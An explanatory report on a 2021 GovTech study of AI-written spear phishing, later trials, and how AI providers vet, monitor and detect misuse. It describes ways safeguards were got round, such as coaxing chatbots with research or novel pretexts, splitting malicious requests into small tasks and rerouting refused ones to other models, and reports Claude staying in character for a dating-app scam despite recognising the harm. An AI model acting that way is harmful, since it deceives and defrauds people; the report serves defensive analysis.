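# Eugene Lim's 2021 proposals for preventing the misuse of AI services in phishing

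## What did Lim's team find in 2021, and what did it recommend?

Phishing is deceptive messaging meant to make people click a link, pay money or reveal information such as a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one recipient, which makes it more convincing but has traditionally been slow to do. Many organisations test their defences with a red team, a group of security staff who have permission to attack their own organisation or a client. In 2021, four security specialists at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) tried using commercial AI services to do much of a red team's phishing work. They reported that this worked, and they proposed ways to stop criminals from doing the same.

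Eugene Lim, a security researcher also known as spaceraccoon, led the work, according to a speaker biography, CS Hub's *Eugene Lim*. He and his co-authors, Glenice Tan, Tan Kee Hock and Timothy Lee, presented it on 5 and 6 August 2021 at Black Hat USA and DEF CON, two large security conferences. The fullest account is the Black Hat white paper and slides, *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021). At Black Hat, Lim explained the attack and Lee the defences, while the other two contributed without speaking, according to SC Media's news report *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input*. Lim, Glenice Tan and Tan Kee Hock gave the DEF CON talk, *Hacking Humans with AI as a Service* (2021), and thanked Lee as a contributing author. The Black Hat slides open with a notice against attributing the material to any entity, so the proposals are the four authors'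 own and not Singapore government policy.

### Why rented AI seemed to change the threat

With AI as a service (AIaaS), a company runs AI models on its own computers and rents out access over the internet. The customer's software sends requests to the model and gets its output through an interface called an API. The 2021 work centred on GPT-3, a language model whose API OpenAI had opened in June 2020.

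Lim and colleagues based part of their argument on cost. On their slides, they put the price of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million and the computing time at 355 years on a single graphics processor. Renting the trained model cost six cents per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or two or three cents for an email of a few hundred words, and an answer took less than a minute.

The other part was ease of use. Anyone could download GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, for free, but running and adapting it took hardware and some skill. A rented model takes in text and returns text, and Lim told the Black Hat audience that this was "a step up in accessibility from open-source language models", as SC Media reported. In the DEF CON abstract, the team claimed that even low-skilled attackers with limited resources could copy its methods. But the owner of a rented model can also see what customers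 do with it and cut them off.

The team's system combined two AI services. A personality-analysis product, built for sales and recruitment, used a person's public profiles to produce advice on how to approach them, and GPT-3 used that advice to write an email. People then edited the emails because the drafts contained mistakes, such as a deadline that had already passed.

### The three campaigns

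Between February and April 2021, the team ran three phishing exercises in which the same people received one email written by the red team and one from the AI system. The team called these "authorised simulated phishing exercises", which suggests that the recipients' organisations had given permission, though SC Media described the recipients as volunteers. In the first stage, the team sent everyone a mass email and counted who clicked.

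| Campaign | People | Clicked the AI email | Clicked the human email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 117 | 10 | 11 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 152 | 17 (11.2%) | 11 (7.2%) |

Lim said at Black Hat that the AI system had "significantly outperformed" the manual one in two of three campaigns. In the abstract of the talk, *Turing in a Box* (2021), Tan and Lim said more simply that AI-generated content outperformed the red team's. Both statements match the raw counts, but the counts are small. The two campaigns in which the AI system did better included 35 people in total, and the one in which it did slightly worse included 117.

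Pooling the three gives a gap of four percentage points. If the two kinds of email were equally effective, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.23 on a simple two-proportion test). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 points in favour of the human emails to about 10 points in favour of the AI emails.

That test is rough because it treats the two columns as different people. A paired test requires the number of people in campaign B who clicked both emails, which can't be worked out from the totals. The paired p-value ranges from about 0.35, if nobody in campaign B clicked both, to about 0.07, if ten people did, so the pooled result cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. Campaign A comes close by itself (five clicks to none, p of about 0.06), but it is the most favourable of the three, and picking it out afterwards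 would overstate the case.

The most striking figures in the press came from even smaller groups. SC Media reported that personalised AI emails reached "up to 60% clicks", and that up to 80% of people went on to fill in a form on the fake site. These figures represent three out of five people and four out of five. Three clicks from five people is compatible with a true click rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

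Those five people were also not typical, because the personalised emails went only to people who had already clicked in the first stage. The team was therefore measuring how often people who had clicked once would click again. It had no human result for comparison, since the red team's mass emails had done so poorly that Lim and colleagues left spear phishing out of the human arm.

Some of the other flaws may have made the AI look less effective than it was. Browsers flagged the web domain used in its emails, which probably reduced clicks. The human emails went out first in each campaign, and people who had just received one phishing email may have been warier of the next, although the order could also have had the opposite effect. Lim's team was also reporting on the success of a system it had built and whose emails it had edited. The team edited them with a professional's sense of what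 employees fall for, which a low-skilled criminal would not have. This weakens the claim that anyone could get the same results.

The team acknowledged on its slides that the testing had limitations, and it planned a second round. It does not appear to have published one.

### What later trials add

The 2021 results are not enough to conclude that AI writes better phishing emails than people do. Other researchers have since run larger and better-controlled comparisons, and their results have varied with the model and the kind of email.

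In an early test, phishing emails generated by GPT drew fewer clicks than emails people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules about what makes a message believable. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), a group that included the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding sent emails to 112 recruits. Between 30% and 44% clicked on the GPT emails, compared with 69% to 79% for the V-Triad emails and 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails.

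The GovTech team found human editing necessary in 2021, but it added almost nothing to the click rate in a later study with newer models. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 participants to four groups in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published in a journal in February 2026. The click rate was 12% for a lightly adapted spam email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent alone, and 56% when people could correct the AI's work.

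The gap between 12% and 54% is large enough to trust, but the tie between AI and experts is less certain. With about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% is consistent with a true rate of about 35% to 71%. A formatting fault also made the link appear in an unintended expanded form in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those clicked. About five of the other 13 recipients clicked, or 38%, so the AI emails might have had the higher click rate without the fault. However, the AI emails drew on each person's own projects and interests, while the experts wrote one message to suit many kinds of researcher. The trial is therefore more a comparison of these two methods than of AI and experts working with the same information.

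Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest test that includes personalised emails, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of a university as part of its security training. Generic emails had similar click rates whether written by AI (3.7%) or a human (4.1%). This comparison is the closest match to the GovTech team's first stage, and it suggests that the pooled gap in 2021 was mostly noise. The click rate was 10.0% for personalised AI emails and 24.2% for personalised emails written by a senior researcher, though only 100 people were sent one of the researcher's emails.

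The advantage of personalisation is somewhat smaller than these figures imply, because only staff with a public profile could receive a personalised email. When the researchers sent generic emails to some staff with such profiles, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. The test conditions were also unfavourable to the AI. *AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, notes that the team used only simple models on its own machines, and that the participants had received training and knew a test was coming.

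Taken together, the trials support the claim that AI can produce passable spear phishing for almost nothing, but not the stronger claim that it outperforms skilled people at phishing. The weaker claim is enough to justify the GovTech team's recommendations. Czybik and colleagues got 24 clicks from 100 handwritten emails that took nearly 12 hours to prepare, and 330 clicks from 3,310 automated ones that cost about three cents each. An attacker who needs only one careless employee will prefer the automated emails, even though each handwritten one is more likely to get a click. Heiding and colleagues measured a similar saving, from about 34 minutes per target by hand to under three minutes for a person checking the AI's work. Lim was right when he made the same point in 2021, telling his audience that the system saved manpower and time.

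### The recommendations

The team addressed its proposals to AI companies, to governments and business customers, and to ordinary employers:

- AI providers should vet their customers and monitor what they do. OpenAI already reviewed uses of GPT-3 before approving them, but the team found other services that gave instant access without even verifying an email address. Lee said that providers must act as the first line of defence.
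- Defenders should work on detecting AI-written email. The team built a prototype that used GPT-3 itself to help a person judge whether a text came from a machine.
- Suppliers and users of AI should adopt governance rules, such as those in Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework, and keep records that let someone establish later who used a system and for what.
- Employers should train their staff to recognise phishing and give them an easy way to report it.

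Lee told the Black Hat audience that businesses may need to put more emphasis on training employees, but the evidence in the team's slides was mixed. To support the recommendation, Lim and colleagues cited a 2016 report in which PhishMe, a company that sold phishing simulations, said employees became less susceptible after four simulated attacks. Earlier in the talk, they had cited a 2020 benchmark in which 19.8% of employees clicked on phishing links even though their employers had a training programme.

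Later researchers have been more doubtful about training. Heiding and colleagues think it is unlikely to protect people well enough, especially against AI-written attacks. They cite earlier work on low engagement, infrequent sessions, material that dates quickly and lessons that people soon forget. The university trial partly supports this view. Its participants had received links to training material a week before the emails began, and one in ten still clicked on a personalised AI message. Clicks on generic emails did fall, from between 5% and 7% in the university's two 2024 exercises to about 4%. Czybik and colleagues think growing awareness may be the reason, but acknowledge that holidays and unused accounts could also explain the fall.

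Tarre (2026), in *Singapore phishing drill cuts clicks as training pays*, reported on a national exercise in Singapore, where organisers sent more than 8,500 phishing emails to staff at nearly 140 businesses. The share who clicked was 7.4%, down from 17% the year before. But only 25 of the businesses took part both times, so the two figures mostly describe different companies. KnowBe4, one of the exercise's supporters, sells security training. The drop may be real, but this comparison cannot show that training caused it.

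If employers do train people, the training should at least resemble the current threat. Staff trained to spot clumsy wording and password-reset notices are preparing for emails they already resist fairly well. BIFOLD recommends that exercises include messages that appear personal, and that organisations plan for some accounts to be compromised anyway.

The reporting half of the recommendation has attracted less attention but may be the sounder half. Lim and colleagues proposed a reporting tool so that security staff could learn of emails that had slipped past the filters and block similar ones. Not every employee has to be vigilant, since one person's report can protect the rest. Personalisation weakens this defence, because an AI system can send each person a different text, and a filter set to block one will not catch the others. But attackers still have reason to reuse web domains, which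 cost money to replace, so a single report can give defenders a domain to block even when every email is worded differently.

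## Can AI providers keep phishers out by vetting and monitoring customers?

Providers can find and remove some phishers, especially those who run large operations, but they cannot reliably keep phishers out. A phishing email usually looks like an ordinary business email to the company whose model writes it, and a banned customer can come back under another name or switch to another model.

SC Media reported that, besides vetting, monitoring and record-keeping, Lee asked providers to write terms of use that would deter abuse. Lim and colleagues also wanted suppliers to enforce their acceptable-use policies. These controls take effect at different times and give a provider different information.

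| Control | When it acts | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Before access | Who the customer is and what they say they want |
| Acceptable-use rules | From sign-up | Nothing directly, but the rules give it grounds for a ban |
| Rate limits | During use | How much text a customer requests, and how fast |
| Monitoring | During use | Requests, outputs and patterns across accounts |
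| Traceability | After an incident | Which account produced a text, if records survive |

None of them lets the provider see what a customer does with the text. Lim and colleagues showed one of their real prompts on a slide, with the names changed. It gave the target's location and job, asked for an email from his company's human resources department "convincing John Doe to fill up the attached form", and added some advice on tone. GPT-3 produced a polite message about a privacy assessment. A real HR officer could have typed the same request. The email was phishing because the sender was only pretending to work in HR, and OpenAI could not have known that from the request.

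### What strict entry rules achieved in 2021

According to Lim and colleagues, OpenAI required applicants to have a good use case and took between five days and six months to review them. Customers who built an application on GPT-3 then needed a second review before launching it. But Lim told the audience that many companies selling personality analysis offered free trials with instant access, so an attacker could have set up that half of the team's system immediately.

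But the team wrote its phishing emails with GPT-3, the product with the strict rules. The slides do not record what use OpenAI had approved, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a criminal would have passed the review. The experiment does show that an approved customer could get phishing emails out of the model, and the slides mention no intervention by OpenAI.

Vetting can turn away applicants who have no plausible story, and a wait of several months would deter a criminal in a hurry. But the check happens before approval, so it can't control what a customer types later. The second review would probably not have helped much either, because someone who only wants text to paste into an email has no application to launch. OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers at the time but only a little over 300 live applications.

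### OpenAI's move from approval to monitoring

On 18 November 2021, fifteen weeks after the Black Hat talk, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, the slow entry check that the GovTech team admired. Developers in supported countries could now start using GPT-3 as soon as they signed up. The company said that better safeguards had made this possible. It still reviewed apps before launch and monitored for misuse, and it offered developers a free content filter. It also published a list of banned content, which included unsolicited bulk messages and attempts to defraud people.

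Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. The company had built its rules and detection systems around risks such as misleading political content and malware, but then found people using the model to advertise dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. It was slower to act on types of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

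This is a fairly good argument for monitoring, because a monitoring team can learn from what customers actually do, while someone vetting new customers can ask only about kinds of abuse that people have already thought of. But "hundreds" counts only the people OpenAI caught, so the number it missed is unknown.

OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles. In a pilot study of longer outputs, it found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. They would not have hindered phishing, since phishing emails are short. Rate limits are more useful against bulk spam that varies by recipient, because a phisher who sends the same email to a whole company needs the model only once.

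Neither of these OpenAI documents mentions the Singapore study. OpenAI traced its interest in misuse to its own research in 2018 and 2019, and it was already reviewing and monitoring customers when the GovTech team spoke. The team was largely asking other companies to do what OpenAI was already doing. No provider appears to have credited the 2021 work since, so although later measures resemble its proposals, they aren't evidence that it influenced providers.

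### Identity checks in 2026

AI providers returned to stricter vetting in 2026, mainly because models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. It also restricted one model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. In April Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began requiring a physical government ID and a live selfie for certain features. Persona, another company, handles the checks, and Anthropic said it would not train models on the identity data.

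The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company updated in October 2026, are much more detailed than anything Lim's team described. The programme relaxes Claude's restrictions on security work for approved customers, in three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply with photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
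- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and the development of tools for them. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target time.

A government red team applying for the middle tier must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply evidence of its expertise. Anthropic accepts conference talks as evidence, so the GovTech team could presumably have submitted its Black Hat presentation.

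However, none of the tier descriptions mentions phishing or persuasive writing. A red team might be able to fit simulated phishing under "adversary emulation", which means imitating a real attacker's methods. But the programme unlocks technical work that Claude would otherwise block, and someone who wants a polite email written as if from an HR department does not need to unlock anything. Anthropic would find it hard to change this, because salespeople, charities and real HR departments ask for persuasive emails all the time. Providers can require an identity check for exploit development because few customers do that work, but the same requirement for email writing would apply to nearly everyone.

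### What monitoring has caught

The best public evidence on monitoring comes from threat reports, in which providers describe customers they have banned. Providers choose which cases to include, so the reports show what monitoring can catch but not how often it succeeds.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one by an espionage group that it linked to Russia. The group had automated much of its phishing with Claude, using AI workflows to research and register web domains, set up servers, send the emails and check whether the attacks had worked. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. A provider has far more to notice when criminals hand over this much work than when they ask for a single email, and the GovTech team's requests to OpenAI in 2021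 produced only the text.

Another case shows how little a provider may learn from the text alone. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play fake people on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, roughly 90 per person. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in any single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

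This was a romance scam, not phishing, but both pose the same problem for a provider because the words are harmless and the lie is about who is sending them. The accounts offered better clues than the messages. Most belonged to networks that resell access to AI models from China, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its general detection of account abuse. For this kind of fraud, a provider may do better to look for odd patterns of sign-up, payment and traffic than to read messages for signs of bad intent.

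AI providers can also get help from other companies in finding scammers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for investment, romance and gambling scams, and to impersonate the police. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, which carried some of the conversations. Unlike an AI provider, a messaging company can see victims' complaints and the behaviour of the sending account.

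Customer records can help providers identify accounts used for phishing. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts, banned that year, that had used ChatGPT to support phishing. In at least one instance, someone had reportedly registered a ChatGPT account with the same email address that sent phishing messages. More careful criminals will avoid this mistake, but the case still supports the GovTech team's complaint about services that did not even verify an email address, since a provider that collects no such detail has nothing to match against a victim's report.

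Records can also point to the wrong person. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so even perfect vetting of that customer would not have prevented the attacks. Anthropic now requires members of its verification programme to replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even in the lowest tier, so a stolen key would then stop working within a week.

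### How far refusals help

Developers now train models to refuse harmful requests, a control the GovTech team did not have in 2021. In 2025, Reuters reporters and Fred Heiding tested this by asking six leading chatbots to help with phishing emails aimed at older people. Some refused at first, but light coaxing, such as a claim that the email was for research or a novel, was often enough. The reporters and Heiding then sent some of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked.

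Refusals may work better when a user is open about a criminal purpose. Anthropic described an Iranian operator who used free accounts to build phishing pages, including a fake login page for an antivirus product. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the operator split the work into small web-development tasks spread over several sessions.

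The figure comes from one campaign and is not a general success rate, but a 90% refusal rate does not offer much protection by itself. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of seven attempts would be more likely than not to succeed. Refusals may be more useful for monitoring, since a person who makes nine openly criminal requests to get one answer has given the provider nine reasons to look at the account. Reuters's coaxing would be harder to spot, because many people who say they are writing a novel are telling the truth.

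### Privacy and the burden on honest customers

To monitor its customers, a company has to examine what they write, and most of them have done nothing wrong. Some businesses therefore pay for services that keep no record of their requests. These services also appeal to criminals and others who want to avoid scrutiny. Anthropic found that a platform for virologists in countries it does not serve had reached Claude through such a service, which hid the content of the virologists' work.

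As a compromise, Anthropic requires data retention for members of its verification programme, with exemptions for some organisations. That seems reasonable for people who want help attacking computer systems. Keeping everyone's emails for long periods to catch phishers is harder to justify, because the emails reveal so little about intent. Sign-up and payment records are less intrusive and, on the evidence of the dating network, probably more useful.

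Identity checks can also exclude honest applicants. Under Anthropic's rules, an independent researcher cannot get Red Team Access at all, and a small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Unlike honest applicants, a criminal can use someone else's name and history to meet these requirements.

Providers also ban the wrong people. On 8 November 2026, many users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Some paid $200 a month and said they had received no warning, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), found that most reports involved shared or resold accounts, though some people said they had only used their accounts normally. People were still speculating about the reasons for the bans that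 day. In an earlier and clearer case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account 11 days later.

A provider can reduce this harm with warnings, quick appeals and checks that apply only to risky features. It should also consider the benefits that would be lost by making access harder. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate can include only the scams that OpenAI recognises. Even so, requiring identity documents would probably deter people who want to ask whether a strange message is genuine.

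### Where banned phishers go

Many banned customers come back. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, but its operator regained access within days and was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Other groups hold accounts in bulk. One pool contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which its users had disguised with throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections that appeared to come from private homes. When Anthropic shut the pool down, the users quickly moved their traffic to a second one. They were copying Claude's abilities to train a rival model, but the dating network relied on the same kind of reseller.

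Providers have started to act against the resellers. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI limited how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card in early November 2026, and that its new policies from 20 November require companies that resell access to its models to get approval. These measures are closer to what the GovTech team asked for than the programmes for security professionals are, because they apply to ordinary accounts. They make each new identity more expensive without requiring every customer to show a passport.

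Phishers can also go to a more permissive provider. The operator of the virologists' platform wrote software that automatically sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. OpenAI likewise reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the actors it banned were increasingly using several models. Providers can share what they find, as Anthropic did with the other companies whose models the dating network used, but this works only among companies that want to cooperate. The GovTech team had already warned in 2021 that future services might have lower barriers than OpenAI's.

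Open-weight models are even harder to control, because anyone can download them and run them outside the developer's service, where the developer can't vet customers, monitor traffic or ban accounts. The university trial by Czybik and colleagues showed that simple models run locally are good enough for phishing. AI Directory described a test for a WIRED reporter in which DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, kept up a tailored conversation over several emails while steering its target towards a link.

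Some attackers still choose models that a provider can monitor. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda operations that used ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI could not determine why they used ChatGPT when they could have used Chinese open-weight models. Convenience is a plausible reason, and so is quality, particularly for groups that want an AI system to write software and run servers as well as compose messages. A ban can set such a group back by weeks. It hinders someone who wants a few convincing emails much less, because a free model on their own computer can write them.

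## Can defenders detect phishing emails written by AI?

Software can often recognise long, unedited text from an AI model, but it does worse once someone has edited or rewritten it. Knowing that AI wrote an email is also little help against phishing, because honest people use AI to write email too. Models trained to detect deceptive intent look more promising. The GovTech team worked mostly on recognising AI authorship, and its prototype extended an existing tool called GLTR, the Giant Language Model Test Room.

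### How GLTR works

A language model writes by prediction. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, applied the same process to finished text. Their tool takes each token in turn, has a model predict it from its context, and compares the prediction with the token that is really there. It reports three measurements:

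- the probability that the model gave to the actual token
- the token's rank among the model's predictions, where 1 is the most likely
- the entropy of the prediction, which is how uncertain the model was about what would come next.

The formula for entropy is H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), where p(w) is the probability of a candidate token w and the sum covers every candidate. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely candidates give an entropy of 2 bits. If one candidate has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

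GLTR colours each word by its rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Suppose a colleague writes "Please bung me the form before cake." With made-up ranks, the result might look like this:

| Word | Rank | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| bung | 8,000 | Purple |
| me | 3 | Green |
| the | 2 | Green |
| form | 9 | Green |
| before | 14 | Yellow |
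| cake | 700 | Red |

A model would more likely have written "Please send me the form before Friday", which might be green and yellow throughout. Text generators usually pick words from the top of the list, because picking freely from the bottom makes the text incoherent. People don't have that restriction. Gehrmann and colleagues found that people use low-ranked words even where the entropy is low, meaning that the model gives nearly all the probability to something else.

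In their tests, human text contained words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine text. A classifier using only the ranks scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also tested the tool with 35 students, whose accuracy rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. The students had a short tutorial between the two rounds, which may account for some of the gain.

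### The GPT-3 version

The public version of GLTR used GPT-2 and another small model, BERT, to make the predictions. Lim and colleagues replaced them with GPT-3. OpenAI's API showed only the top 100 predictions for each token, so the tool could not measure how far outside the top 100 a token ranked.

The team collected 100 samples from each of four sources and scored the first 100 tokens of each. The human samples used words outside the top 100:

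- 7.23 times as often as text from GPT-3
- 4.57 times as often as text from GPT-2
- 2.88 times as often as text from a fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning one with extra training on a narrower set of texts.

These are large differences between groups, but a defender has to judge one email at a time, and the team gave no error rates. Suppose human emails averaged 7.2 such words per 100 tokens and the fine-tuned model's emails averaged 2.5, which matches the reported ratio, and that the words occurred at random. A rule that labeled a 100-token email as AI-written if it contained four or fewer of these words would mislabel about 16% of the human emails and miss about 11% of the AI ones. Real writers vary more than this calculation assumes, so the actual error rates would probably be higher.

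The results are also discouraging because the gap was widest for GPT-3, which did the scoring, and narrowest for the model with specialised training. A criminal who wants convincing emails has good reason to specialise a model, and a defender rarely knows which model the criminal used.

A more basic problem is that all the human-written samples were real phishing emails. These often contain spelling mistakes and strange phrasing, to which a language model assigns low probability, so the detector may partly have been picking up bad English. The team did not test it on ordinary business email, which is formulaic and might look much more like machine text. Even a correct "human" label could make a phishing email seem safe.

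In the abstract of the Black Hat talk, the team used the phrase "accurately distinguish" about its detector. In the slides, the team was more cautious and, on this evidence, more accurate. It called current approaches "brittle and model-dependent" and suggested that tools that assist human readers could work better. It also quoted OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2019 that detection from content alone was not accurate enough to be used on its own. The team promised a larger study of the detector, but none appears to have followed.

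Research at the time supported this caution. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020), a survey that the team relied on, noted that GLTR could identify machine-written text fairly easily but could not give much confidence that a text was written by a human. It also described an attack on a stronger detector, in which trivial changes to machine-written text reduced the share detected from 97% to under 1%.

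The prototype would be difficult to run today. OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. GLTR needs probabilities for text that someone else has written, but by 2025 OpenAI's chat API returned them only for text the model was writing, and for at most 20 alternatives per token. Anthropic's API returned no probabilities. Defenders can still get every probability by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but this would measure how well that model predicts the email, and a different model may have written it.

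### Why AI authorship is a poor sign of phishing

The main problem is that a machine-written email need not be malicious, and better measurements would not solve it. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing, and AI wrote half of the phishing emails and 30% of the legitimate ones.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
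| Total | 3,020 | 6,980 | 10,000 |

A detector that recognised AI authorship perfectly would flag 3,020 emails, of which only 1.7% would be phishing, compared with 1% of emails picked at random. It would also miss the 50 phishing emails that people wrote. If AI had written all 100 phishing emails, the detector would catch them all, but about 97% of the emails it flagged would still be legitimate.

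Jawahar and colleagues made the same objection in general terms. Detectors treat machine-written text as fake, but companies generate truthful text automatically, and an attacker can alter a few facts in something a person wrote.

How much malicious email AI writes is uncertain, but researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda Networks, an email security company, have made one good estimate. They ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They calibrated the detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT existed, when almost any email flagged as AI-written had to be a false alarm. By April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as someone like a manager or supplier. The share may differ among malicious emails that Barracuda missed.

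In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeat a much higher figure from the training company KnowBe4, that 82% of phishing emails involve language models. "Involve" may cover much more than writing the text, and the Barracuda study is the safer guide because its method is public. If Barracuda's 14% applied to the phishing in the example above, only 14 of 2,984 AI-written emails would be phishing, or about 0.5%, so an AI-written email would be less likely to be phishing than the average email.

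According to Columbia Engineering, attackers mostly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, while their tactics stay much the same. Honest employees also use AI to correct their writing, so detectors have even fewer clues for distinguishing phishing from legitimate email.

Signs of AI can still help an analyst who has other evidence. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* describes a phishing campaign that Microsoft detected in August 2025, in which an attached file contained overly elaborate code with long, descriptive names typical of AI. Few legitimate emails carry such code, so these signs were stronger evidence of phishing than signs of AI in ordinary polite text would be. Sublime sells email security and has an interest in such signals, but it is reasonable to use them as one clue among several.

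### How reliable AI-text detectors are now

Commercial detectors have improved since 2021, at least on text that is entirely human or entirely AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely labelled essays as AI when applicants had submitted them before ChatGPT's release. But the detectors also have a "mixed" label, and GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers counted that label and accepted less confident verdicts.

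Office workers probably often write an email themselves and then have AI tidy it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested this kind of editing on the abstracts of academic papers. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. After AI had lightly edited human abstracts, Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of them and GPTZero between 38% and 49%. When software rewrote AI text to seem more human, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of the texts. Detectors could therefore flag honest employees who use AI to improve their grammar and miss phishing emails that criminals have made a modest effort to disguise.

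Detectors also misjudge some groups of writers more often than others. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. When the researchers had AI revise the essays, the rate fell to about 12%. Schnell warns that the result may not apply to current detectors, and the low error rates on admissions essays suggest that some have improved a great deal.

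Detection remains a problem in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one freely available detector flagged 81% of human-written Kazakh passages as machine-written and rated human text as more machine-like than machine text. GLTR belongs to a family of methods that need no training examples. When the researchers calibrated methods of this kind on Kazakh, false alarms stayed near 1%, but the methods missed much of the machine text.

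Combining detectors can reduce how often human writing is wrongly flagged as AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022 and found that their mistakes were almost unrelated. Only 5,278 pages, about 0.3%, were flagged by both. This makes agreement between detectors useful for measuring how much AI text is on the web. It does not help much with phishing, because the perfect detector in the example above never wrongly flagged human writing and was still nearly useless.

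### Judging intent instead

A defender can instead have a language model judge whether an email is suspicious, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Lim and colleagues foresaw this use in their white paper. In an early study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, four models were good at recognising malicious intent, sometimes better than people but often slightly less accurate.

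Heiding and colleagues later tested newer models on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of about the same age, did far worse, catching only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to real people and flagging two of the legitimate emails. A company therefore can't assume that any leading chatbot will detect phishing reliably.

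The Claude result is impressive but comes from a narrow test. A single tool, using one prompt template, wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails, and Claude caught all 301. Its ten misses were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from public archives and a researcher's inbox, which Heiding and colleagues had expected Claude to detect easily. Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and the address may have looked more suspicious in the researchers' emails than it would in a real attack.

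Eighteen legitimate emails are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Claude flagged none of them, but its true rate could still be as high as about 18%, which would mean nearly 1,800 false alarms in a company with 9,900 legitimate emails. If the true rate were 1%, Claude would flag about 97 phishing emails and 99 legitimate ones, so about half of its alarms would be real. But even at 18%, about 5% of the flagged emails would be phishing, three times the share that a perfect authorship detector would achieve, and Claude would also catch human-written phishing.

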